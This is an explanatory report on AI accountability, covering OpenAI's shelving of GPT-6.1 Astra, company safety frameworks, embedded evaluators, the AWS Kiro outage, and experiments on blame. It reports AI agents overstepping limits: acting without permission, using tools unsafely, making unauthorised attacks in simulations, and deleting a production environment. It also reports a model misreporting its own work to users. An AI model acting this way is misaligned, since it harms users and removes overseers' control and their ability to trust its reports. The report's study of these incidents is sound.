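OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was meant to complete long tasks with less human help. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved it after internal tests of alignment, the extent to which a model acts as people intend.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when it was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the *Journal*'s report did not identify them.

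The model had also become less inclined to give up when a task was difficult. Jain, quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, described a trade-off between this persistence and caution. For example, an agent asked to repair a program may find that the fault is in a folder it has no permission to open. A persistent agent looks for a way in, while a cautious one stops and asks. Users want an agent to persist, but only within limits they accept. The tests can measure how often each behavior occurs, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

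This is a fuller explanation than companies usually give for a product they did not launch, but it leaves out who made the decision. Jain explained it, but under the framework the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision. Jain's published remarks also omit what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, what scores the model needed, and whether anyone argued for releasing it.

The framework also doesn't clearly cover this case. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels in three areas, and neither staying within instructions nor reporting honestly is one of them. These behaviors could count as safeguards, since the framework lists reliable obedience as one protection against a misbehaving model. Or OpenAI may have used a standard from outside the framework. Either way, outsiders have no written pass mark to compare with the results.

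Without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra, the model the company already had on sale. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Campus Technology reports that in OpenAI's own broader tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because the tests measured different things.

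In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company made the decision alone. A company loses money by holding back its best model, and competitors may use the delay to overtake it. OpenAI's news came out the day before its annual developer conference, which suggests the company was sincere. But Jackson notes that investors had begun to react badly to safety problems, so commercial interests may have favoured caution too. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. They would still depend partly on the company's own evidence, but they would not lose sales by blocking a release.

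OpenAI intends to build later versions on the same base model, the trained system that a laboratory refines into a product. If a later version passes, outsiders will need to know whether further training changed its behaviour generally or only on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 did worse.

### What the system card leaves out

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it considers them necessary. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports that the model resists attempts to talk it out of its restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the company introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

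A reader of a system card learns what OpenAI concluded, but little about how its people reached that conclusion. OpenAI could publish the same card, stating that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, after either of two hypothetical reviews. In the first, seven committee members have two weeks with the final report and all agree. In the second, they have one evening, three object, and the chair recommends release anyway.

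OpenAI records the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. At Anthropic, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the chief executive and the officer, then to the board and the trust. So some evidence of dissent probably exists inside both companies. Neither policy requires the company to publish that evidence, give reviewers a minimum amount of time, or name the person who accepted the remaining risk in a particular case. Committee members might speak less freely if they expected their objections to become public. The companies could avoid that by publishing the number of dissenters and their arguments without names.

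OpenAI's promise also covers only models it releases, so it can shelve a model and publish less about that decision than it would have to publish about a launch. New York's hiring audits showed that even with a full set of published figures, readers may not learn who used them or how.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

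- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

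The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions.

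A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee says that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting where nobody took notes. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the employee said. Facts about who exercised responsibility often exist only in people's memories, so this rule affects them more than it affects test results.

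Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators may ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. The critics are right that an ordinary employee has wider access, but the pilot still gives outsiders unreleased models, training data and source code, which readers of a system card don't get. The evaluators can publish criticism, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

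The other new check comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI says the embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But they cover less than an audit of all its safety controls would, and in its November announcement OpenAI introduced evaluators, not an auditor. OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee in 2025, so the existence of one does not show that the accord has changed anything.

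By late November, OpenAI's embedded evaluation had begun but had not yet produced reports, and the auditor promised under the accord was not yet in place. Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators is better documented than any work those evaluators have done. That same month, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The lawsuit is a more adversarial check, and a court can order a company to hand over internal records without first agreeing terms with it, as one did with UnitedHealth.

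### Whether written rules make a decision contestable

Both companies argue that formal rules make them accountable. A written rule lets an employee who opposes a release show that the company is about to break a promise, when otherwise the employee could argue only that the release seems unwise. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is a good test of this argument because it changed the main promise.

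Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the 2025 version, however, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would instead use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has distinguished what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations by itself.

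Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have or will soon have such a model, and all of them have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures or wait. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

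Suppose such a model is ready in March, but its safeguards need until September. Anthropic must wait if it expects no rival before the following year, but if it expects one in May, the first promise probably does not apply. Under the old policy, an employee who objected had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now the employee must also show that competitors are far behind or that all of them are safer, and an employee knows much less about competitors than about Anthropic's own safeguards.

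Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none will stop.

The rewrite also requires Anthropic to explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rival models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can use this reporting to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptable, even while it proceeds. Critics outside the company can therefore dispute more of its reasoning, although they have fewer broken promises to cite.

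OpenAI's framework has had a similar test. In 2025 the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework. The company had already paused some training and tightened its safeguards, so the old text did not stop it from acting. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had missed its expectation because the company had published it, which supports the companies' argument. But outsiders could not make OpenAI finish the new version first.

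At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version with a list of changes, so anyone can see which commitments it has dropped. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory in only two cases. One is when the trust requests it. The other is when a model crosses the threshold for automating research, which GovAI calls a very high bar, and the public version of the report omits important information. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

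## Amazon and coding agents: from permission to a change in production

Engineers who run large online services change them continually, and they increasingly leave this work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands. In December 2025 an agent was involved in a long interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing power to other organisations. Amazon and the people who described the incident to the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the agent caused it.

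### Permissions as decisions made in advance

"Production" is engineers' term for the version of a service that customers use. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a billing page that shows the wrong totals. The agent may write a correction and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read before it becomes part of the software. Or it may work directly on production but ask for the engineer's approval before each command. If the engineer has turned those requests off, the agent runs the commands without anyone seeing the change first.

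The agent's role, a named set of permissions, determines whether it can, for example, read files, restart servers or delete a database. If the role allows deletion and nobody has to approve the agent's commands, the last person who could have prevented a deletion may be whoever granted the role, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose.

An agent whose role excludes deletion can't delete the database, however tired people are. But whoever sets permissions must decide on a whole class of actions without knowing the circumstances of each one. A carelessly written role that allows the routine deletion of a test copy also allows deletion of the live database, which may be a disaster. Companies also give experienced engineers broad roles because they trust them not to use most of the permissions. An agent given such a role has the same permissions, but the company may have much less reason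 to trust its judgement.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, use a five-level scale, adapted from older research on automation, to describe how developers and AI can divide a task:

| Level | Developer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Decides and acts | Has no part |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| Consensual | Must approve the result | Produces the work |
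| Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts |
| Full automation | Has little or no part | Decides and acts |

Choudhuri and colleagues place the decision-making boundary between the consensual and monitored levels, where the developer's approval stops being compulsory. A team can cross this boundary by accident if its members believe they approve everything but have given the agent a role that lets it act without their approval.

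### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service AWS customers use to see what they are spending, failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported on 19 February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system without human intervention. Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that, according to four people familiar with the matter, the agent had determined that the best course was to delete and recreate the environment the service ran in.

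Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Stack reported that the engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, which the company called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. If so, somebody had either changed that setting or given an approval that covered the deletion.

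Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to compare Amazon's public statement with the recollections of unnamed staff.

If the newspaper's sources are right, the responsible people include the engineers who left the agent unsupervised and the managers who let them. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked adoption closely, according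 to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An engineer can meet that goal by accepting a few suggestions, so it doesn't explain why anyone let an agent work unsupervised, but it does reward using the tools whether or not anyone checks their work.

Amazon attributes the fault to the access controls but does not identify in its statement who configured the engineer's role, which was broader than expected. The engineer may not have configured it, although "user error" sounds like a criticism of the engineer. Even on Amazon's account, much of the responsibility may therefore lie with whoever set up the role and whoever was supposed to check it.

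Both accounts can be partly right because they concern different steps. If Kiro did delete the environment, a narrower role would have prevented the outage by blocking the command, and so would an engineer who read the agent's plan and rejected it. Evidence that the role was misconfigured therefore doesn't rule out the lack of supervision as another cause.

Amazon went further and called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The role did allow a person to do the same thing, but that doesn't mean a person was equally likely to do it. Suppose that engineers with this role choose to delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000, and an agent does so in one out of 500. With the same permissions, each repair would be 20 times as risky when the agent does it, and a role that was acceptable for people would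 be too broad for the agent. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon could help settle that question by publishing the comparison behind its claim.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has since described behaviour much like Kiro's reported choice. He explained in June 2026 that an agent asked to upgrade a database can fixate on a destructive method, such as deleting the database and recreating it. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Brandwine calls this "goal-seeking behavior" and that it requires no malicious instructions. If agents have this tendency, Kiro's involvement in December was probably not a coincidence, even though better access controls would have contained it.

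The sources also described an earlier outage involving Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it also told journalists that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong but affected only Amazon's internal systems.

Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, thinks Amazon protected its product by blaming its engineers. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) credits AWS with owning up to ordinary outages, and contrasts this with the two statements it issued in three weeks to deny that AI was to blame. He objects that Amazon treats the tools as innovation when they work and blames people when they don't. This is a fair criticism of Amazon's public relations, but it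 doesn't prove that the engineer was a moral crumple zone. That depends on whether the engineer knew how broad the role's permissions were and had a chance to see the plan.

### Peer review and a disputed approval rule

After the December incident, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" and gave staff more training in its AI tools. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, whether or not they use AI. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents.

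The wording matters because reviewing access is different from reviewing a change. A colleague who reviews access decides once whether an engineer or agent should have a role, and might notice that the role allows deletion, while one who reviews a change reads what the agent is about to do. Either review could have prevented the outage that the newspaper's sources describe, but only reviewing changes takes more work as agents write more code.

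In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, had emailed staff about new controls on how engineers use AI. One reportedly required a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

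Amazon denied on 11 March that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that do not fit easily with these statements. A paper prepared for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. The phrase was removed before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

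Amazon also announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cites a *Business Insider* report based on internal documents. Engineers had to document their changes to those systems and get two reviews before deploying them. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule covered every change, whether or not the engineer used AI. The evidence supports a temporary tightening of review on critical systems, but it doesn't establish that senior engineers must approve all AI-assisted code.

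Such a rule would probably have missed the one incident in which Amazon admits that AI played a part. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. On the five-level scale, this was only decision support, because a person decided and acted. There was no AI-written code to review, and a senior colleague who consulted the same wiki might have agreed with the advice. Amazon said its systems had allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have", which again suggests that part of the problem lay in limits someone had set beforehand.

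### When output doubles

The more code agents produce, the less time reviewers have for each change. Take an invented team that makes 60 changes a week and spends 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, reviewing them. Agents then double its output, while the time for review stays the same:

| Situation | Changes a week | Reviews per change | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 60 | 1 | 20 |
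| Output doubles | 120 | 1 | 10 |
| Output doubles and the company requires two reviews | 120 | 2 | 5 |

Requiring two reviews here adds no review time, because two people split the same ten minutes for each change. The second reader may notice something the first one missed, but five minutes may not be enough for either of them to understand a complicated change, and each may assume that the other has read it properly.

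The team could keep to 20 minutes per review if it had more time for review, and agents may free that time. Suppose a change that used to take four hours to write now takes one hour of an engineer's attention. The team used to spend 240 hours a week writing 60 changes. It now spends 120 hours writing 120 changes, which frees 120 hours a week. Reviewing each change twice, at 20 minutes per review, would take 80 hours, which is 60 more than the team spent on review before and still leaves it with a saving of 60 hours a week.

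That depends on what managers do with the hours saved. If they cut staff or demand more features, reviewers will again have only five or ten minutes. Quinn makes this objection to Amazon, which prescribed more peer review while laying off thousands of people. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the totals don't show how many code reviewers Amazon lost.

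Developers elsewhere also leave AI-generated code unchecked. In a survey of 1,100 developers, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history). TechTarget, which cites the survey, notes that SonarSource, the company behind it, sells a code-scanning tool. Some of the other 52% check most of the time, and a colleague or an automated test may examine the code after the commit, so the survey doesn't show that 52% of developers let unread code into production.

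James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver give the AI too much freedom. Their code may pass a unit test, which checks one small part in isolation, and then fail when it runs with the rest of the system. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, expects the volume of code to overwhelm human testers, who will turn to AI for help. The person who approves a change would then rely on one AI system to check another's work, as executives at OpenAI already do.

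### Where developers want to keep control

Choudhuri and colleagues studied how much autonomy developers at Microsoft want AI to have. They asked the developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest part over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle, then placed 1,535 answers from 448 people on the five-level scale.

Most of the developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were least willing to grant it autonomy in design, work with other people, and tasks they saw as part of their professional identity. Those with more experience of AI or a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy.

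In one study, developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf. This supports making a named person answer for an agent's work, since people who expect to answer for a result may be more careful about handing over the task. But the study measured attitudes at one time, so it can't show that assigning accountability would change them.

By contrast, the more mental effort a task required, the more willing developers were to let AI make decisions, perhaps because they most wanted help with those tasks. Mistakes may also be hardest to notice there. A developer struggling to understand an old payment system has good reason to want an agent to take over, but is poorly placed to judge whether the agent got it right.

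The developers said what they would accept, but they may act differently when a deadline is close. The researchers invited 8,000 people and had 448 respondents left after removing incomplete, careless and uninformative responses. Those who remained may have thought about the subject more than their colleagues, and Microsoft developers have unusually good access to AI tools. Even so, the reported arrangement in December looks unusual, because most of these developers wanted AI to work under their oversight and the newspaper's sources say that Kiro worked without any.

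### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who has enough time may still not pay attention. Someone who supervises a coding agent may see dozens of requests a day to open a file, run a test or install a package. Nearly all are harmless, but the agent waits for the person to click each time. This leads to approval fatigue, where people keep approving requests but stop looking closely at them.

Brandwine compares approving agents' actions over and over to responding to alarms in an emergency room. New staff run to every beep, but after enough false alarms they stop responding, and eventually they ignore a real one. He thinks people approving agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

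Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm from repeatedly approving an agent's actions outlasts the fatigue. They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to intervene when it fails. An engineer who used to repair servers by hand knew which ones depended on each other. After a year of approving an agent's repairs, the engineer may know less about the servers and have more trouble recognising a dangerous command. Those approvals then do little to restrain the agent, although the engineer is still formally in charge.

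The engineer also has to get the job done while supervising the agent that is doing it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this means following the agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests, or that an agent would do what its plan said. These shortcuts are usually sensible, but a plan to "reset the environment to a clean state" could lead to a deletion, and an engineer who has approved fifty similar plans may not check whether it will.

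Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so if a company trains later models on careless approvals, those models may learn that people accept actions nobody examined.

Their article is a position paper, not an experimental study, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It is still uncertain how quickly engineers lose the ability to supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues still support oversight. They recommend that developers build pauses into agents at important points and design screens that help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They also recommend that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. These measures take time, but they are more likely to help than another reminder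 to check the output.

### Fewer checks in better places

Brandwine draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he says that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people are inconsistent too. He would keep human approval for cases that need it and otherwise rely on narrow permissions, automated controls and complete records. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs distinguish an agent acting on an employee's behalf from the employee acting directly. Under what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", the employee is still responsible if a script their agent wrote causes an outage.

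Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, as Hembree points out. It sells AI services, and customers will run fewer agents if a person has to approve every step. The argument therefore needs careful checking, but the arithmetic supports part of it. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says one engineer on her team may run as many as 50 agents at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). If each agent asked for approval every ten minutes, the engineer would get 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

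Kam sorts decisions by how hard they are to undo, using Amazon's terms "two-way door" for those that are easy to reverse and "one-way door" for those that are very hard to reverse. Her team freely adds optional extensions to Kiro but takes more care over how the product handles memory, because users come to rely on it. She is describing product design, but engineers could use the same distinction to decide which of an agent's actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, three of which delete something, and an engineer has 30 minutes to check them. Checking all 100 would leave 18 seconds for each, while checking only the deletions would leave ten minutes for each, long enough to find out what depends on the item being deleted.

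This only works if someone has sorted the actions correctly. An agent may delete files through a script that looks routine, and a sequence of reversible steps can add up to something irreversible, such as sending private data outside the company. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro's deletion was reversible, but restoring Cost Explorer took 13 hours. A useful rule would have to account for how long recovery takes and who goes without the service in the meantime. Whoever writes that rule is making a decision in advance, much like the one behind the misconfigured role, and a colleague should review it at least as carefully as a code change.

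Brandwine also reports that agents choose safer methods when their instructions explain why an action would cause an outage, and that explaining works much better than only forbidding the action. Explanations may also prevent mistakes that no one thought to prohibit. But they still depend on how the agent responds, and Cornwall warns that such guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". An agent that misunderstands the explanation can still delete the database if its role allows it, so the role's permissions have to be narrow as well.

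Making one person answer for an agent from start to finish also has a weakness. An engineer with 50 agents can't know what each one is doing, and may have to answer for a deletion that a badly configured role made possible. The separate identities in Amazon's logs help distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. But the company would also need to record who granted the agent's role, what the role allowed and who checked it, because otherwise an investigator could find only the engineer's name.

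Kam recommends tracking how often engineers have to roll back a change, or restore the previous version. She prefers this to counting lines of code or pull requests, which people can inflate. A team that replaced step-by-step approval with a few important checks could compare its rollbacks per hundred changes before and after. A rise would suggest that it had removed checks it needed. The comparison would miss failures that nobody can roll back, so the team would have to count those separately.

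## Experiments on who feels responsible and who is blamed

Amazon's rule that employees answer for their agents assigns responsibility in advance. It doesn't determine whether an engineer will feel responsible when an agent deletes something, or whether colleagues will blame the engineer. Psychologists study these questions in experiments, where they can change one feature of a hand-off and keep the rest the same.

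Experiments can measure how much responsibility people feel, how much observers assign to them, and whether either affects what people do. These results can differ. For example, an engineer may feel guilty about an outage that everyone else attributes to a badly configured role, and may still approve the next plan without reading it.

### A colleague or an AI system as partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 online participants. All are set in an imaginary bank, where a team of two checks loan applications against documents such as payslips and decides how much to lend. Some participants read about two people working together, and others about a person doing the same task with an AI system. Participants then learned that an internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake,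 but not which member had caused it.

Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the person and the partner, where 100 meant the person had all of it and 0 meant the partner did. Some participants imagined being the person in the team, while others judged "Employee 1" or a worker called Jo.

| Mistake | Participants in the experiment | Person judged | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner | Effect size (d) |
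|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances | 602 (with the next row) | Employee 1 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | | Employee 1 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending | 601 (with the next row) | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| Discriminatory lending | | Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

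The effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. (The paper's text puts the score for falsified finances at 64.59 and one of its tables at 65.59. The lower figure fits its other calculations better.)

In every comparison, the person was held more responsible when the partner was an AI system. The gap was nearly the same for a minor filing error as for falsified finances. Nyilasy and colleagues call this effect AI-induced human responsibility. They had reason to expect the opposite, because people tend to excuse themselves and have readily blamed algorithms in other studies.

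Their explanation is that people see AI as lacking autonomy. An AI system works within instructions and limits that people have set, so the human partner seems to be the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In the experiment with Employee 1, participants rated which team member had more autonomy. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 when paired with an AI system and about 53 when paired with a colleague. Perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the responsibility assigned to the employee, or a little under half. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and although they thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, this did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

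The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so some may have made the second answer fit the first. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the experiments, that is, publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. A stronger test, which they suggest for future work, would vary how much authority the AI has in the story and check whether the responsibility participants assign changes with it.

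The slider also measures only shares of responsibility, so one party's score can rise only if the other's falls. Suppose a participant rating each party separately would give a person and a human colleague 60 points each, but would give the same person 50 and an AI partner 30. On the slider, the person's share would rise from 50% to 62.5% even though the participant holds them less responsible. Participants also could not assign responsibility to the bank, its managers or the company that built the AI, so anyone who blamed the developer would probably have moved the slider towards the AI.

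In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner scored themselves at 47.8, so on average they put slightly more responsibility on the AI than on themselves. They still accepted more responsibility than participants with a human partner did.

### Restricting the overseer's choices

Organisations put people in charge of machines partly to prevent accidents and partly so that somebody is responsible if one happens. These aims can conflict. A bored or distracted overseer may choose a dangerous action, so software that disables such actions could make the system safer. But if the software leaves only one action, the overseer has nothing to decide, and holding them responsible for the result becomes hard to justify.

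Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this dilemma with 274 people, who each watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe. This left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

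In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, though some looked plausible. Participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly change how responsible people felt. Over the first nine flights, people with one action made more correct decisions, and made them faster, but people with two or four did no better than people with six. The software removed the least suitable actions first, and participants may have been able to avoid those without help.

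In this experiment, the restrictions that preserved people's sense of responsibility did not measurably improve safety, and the one that did left them nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options if a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, such as offering one sensible action beside one that nobody would pick. They also question whether human oversight should be compulsory where performance improves only when the overseer has no real choice.

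The responsibility that the overseers no longer felt did not clearly pass to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all the groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI system's responsibility. Its summary reports no change between groups, but its analysis reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

The tenth flight also shows that a sense of responsibility can be misleading. No available action could have saved the drone, yet people who had several to choose from felt more responsible for the crash than people who had one. An organisation could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by giving them more options but no more control. If something then went wrong, the reviewers might accept blame they did not deserve. Only the overseers gave ratings, so the experiment does not show whether others would blame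 them too.

### Studies in which AI lowers responsibility

In other experiments, people felt less in control when AI took over part of a task. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of answering emails: without AI, with an AI tool that users prompted, and with an AI tool that asked users questions. People's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, was weakest when the tool asked questions. The reported statistics imply only 12 participants, but they ranked the three methods in nearly the same order as one another.

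That sense of agency can differ from people's considered judgement of their part in an outcome. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) measured the two separately and found that people had no instinctive feeling of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer. An engineer who tells an agent to repair a server could therefore know that the instruction caused an outage without feeling that they caused it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that the feeling is a poor guide to causes, since people can feel in control when they are not and lack that feeling when their role is central.

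Observers may also hold a person less responsible as the AI does more. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated the human reviewer and the AI separately, from 1 to 7:

| What the AI did | What the human did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
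|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafted a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect, revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly looked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer in the last row does something close to nominal review. Observers assigned this person the least blame, although Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone implies heavy blame. The observers had just read how small the reviewer's role was, which the public often does not know after a real failure. The AI's role, the human's authority and the chance to intervene all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Liu and Li also cannot reconstruct why 18 of the 318 people they recruited are missing from the analysis.

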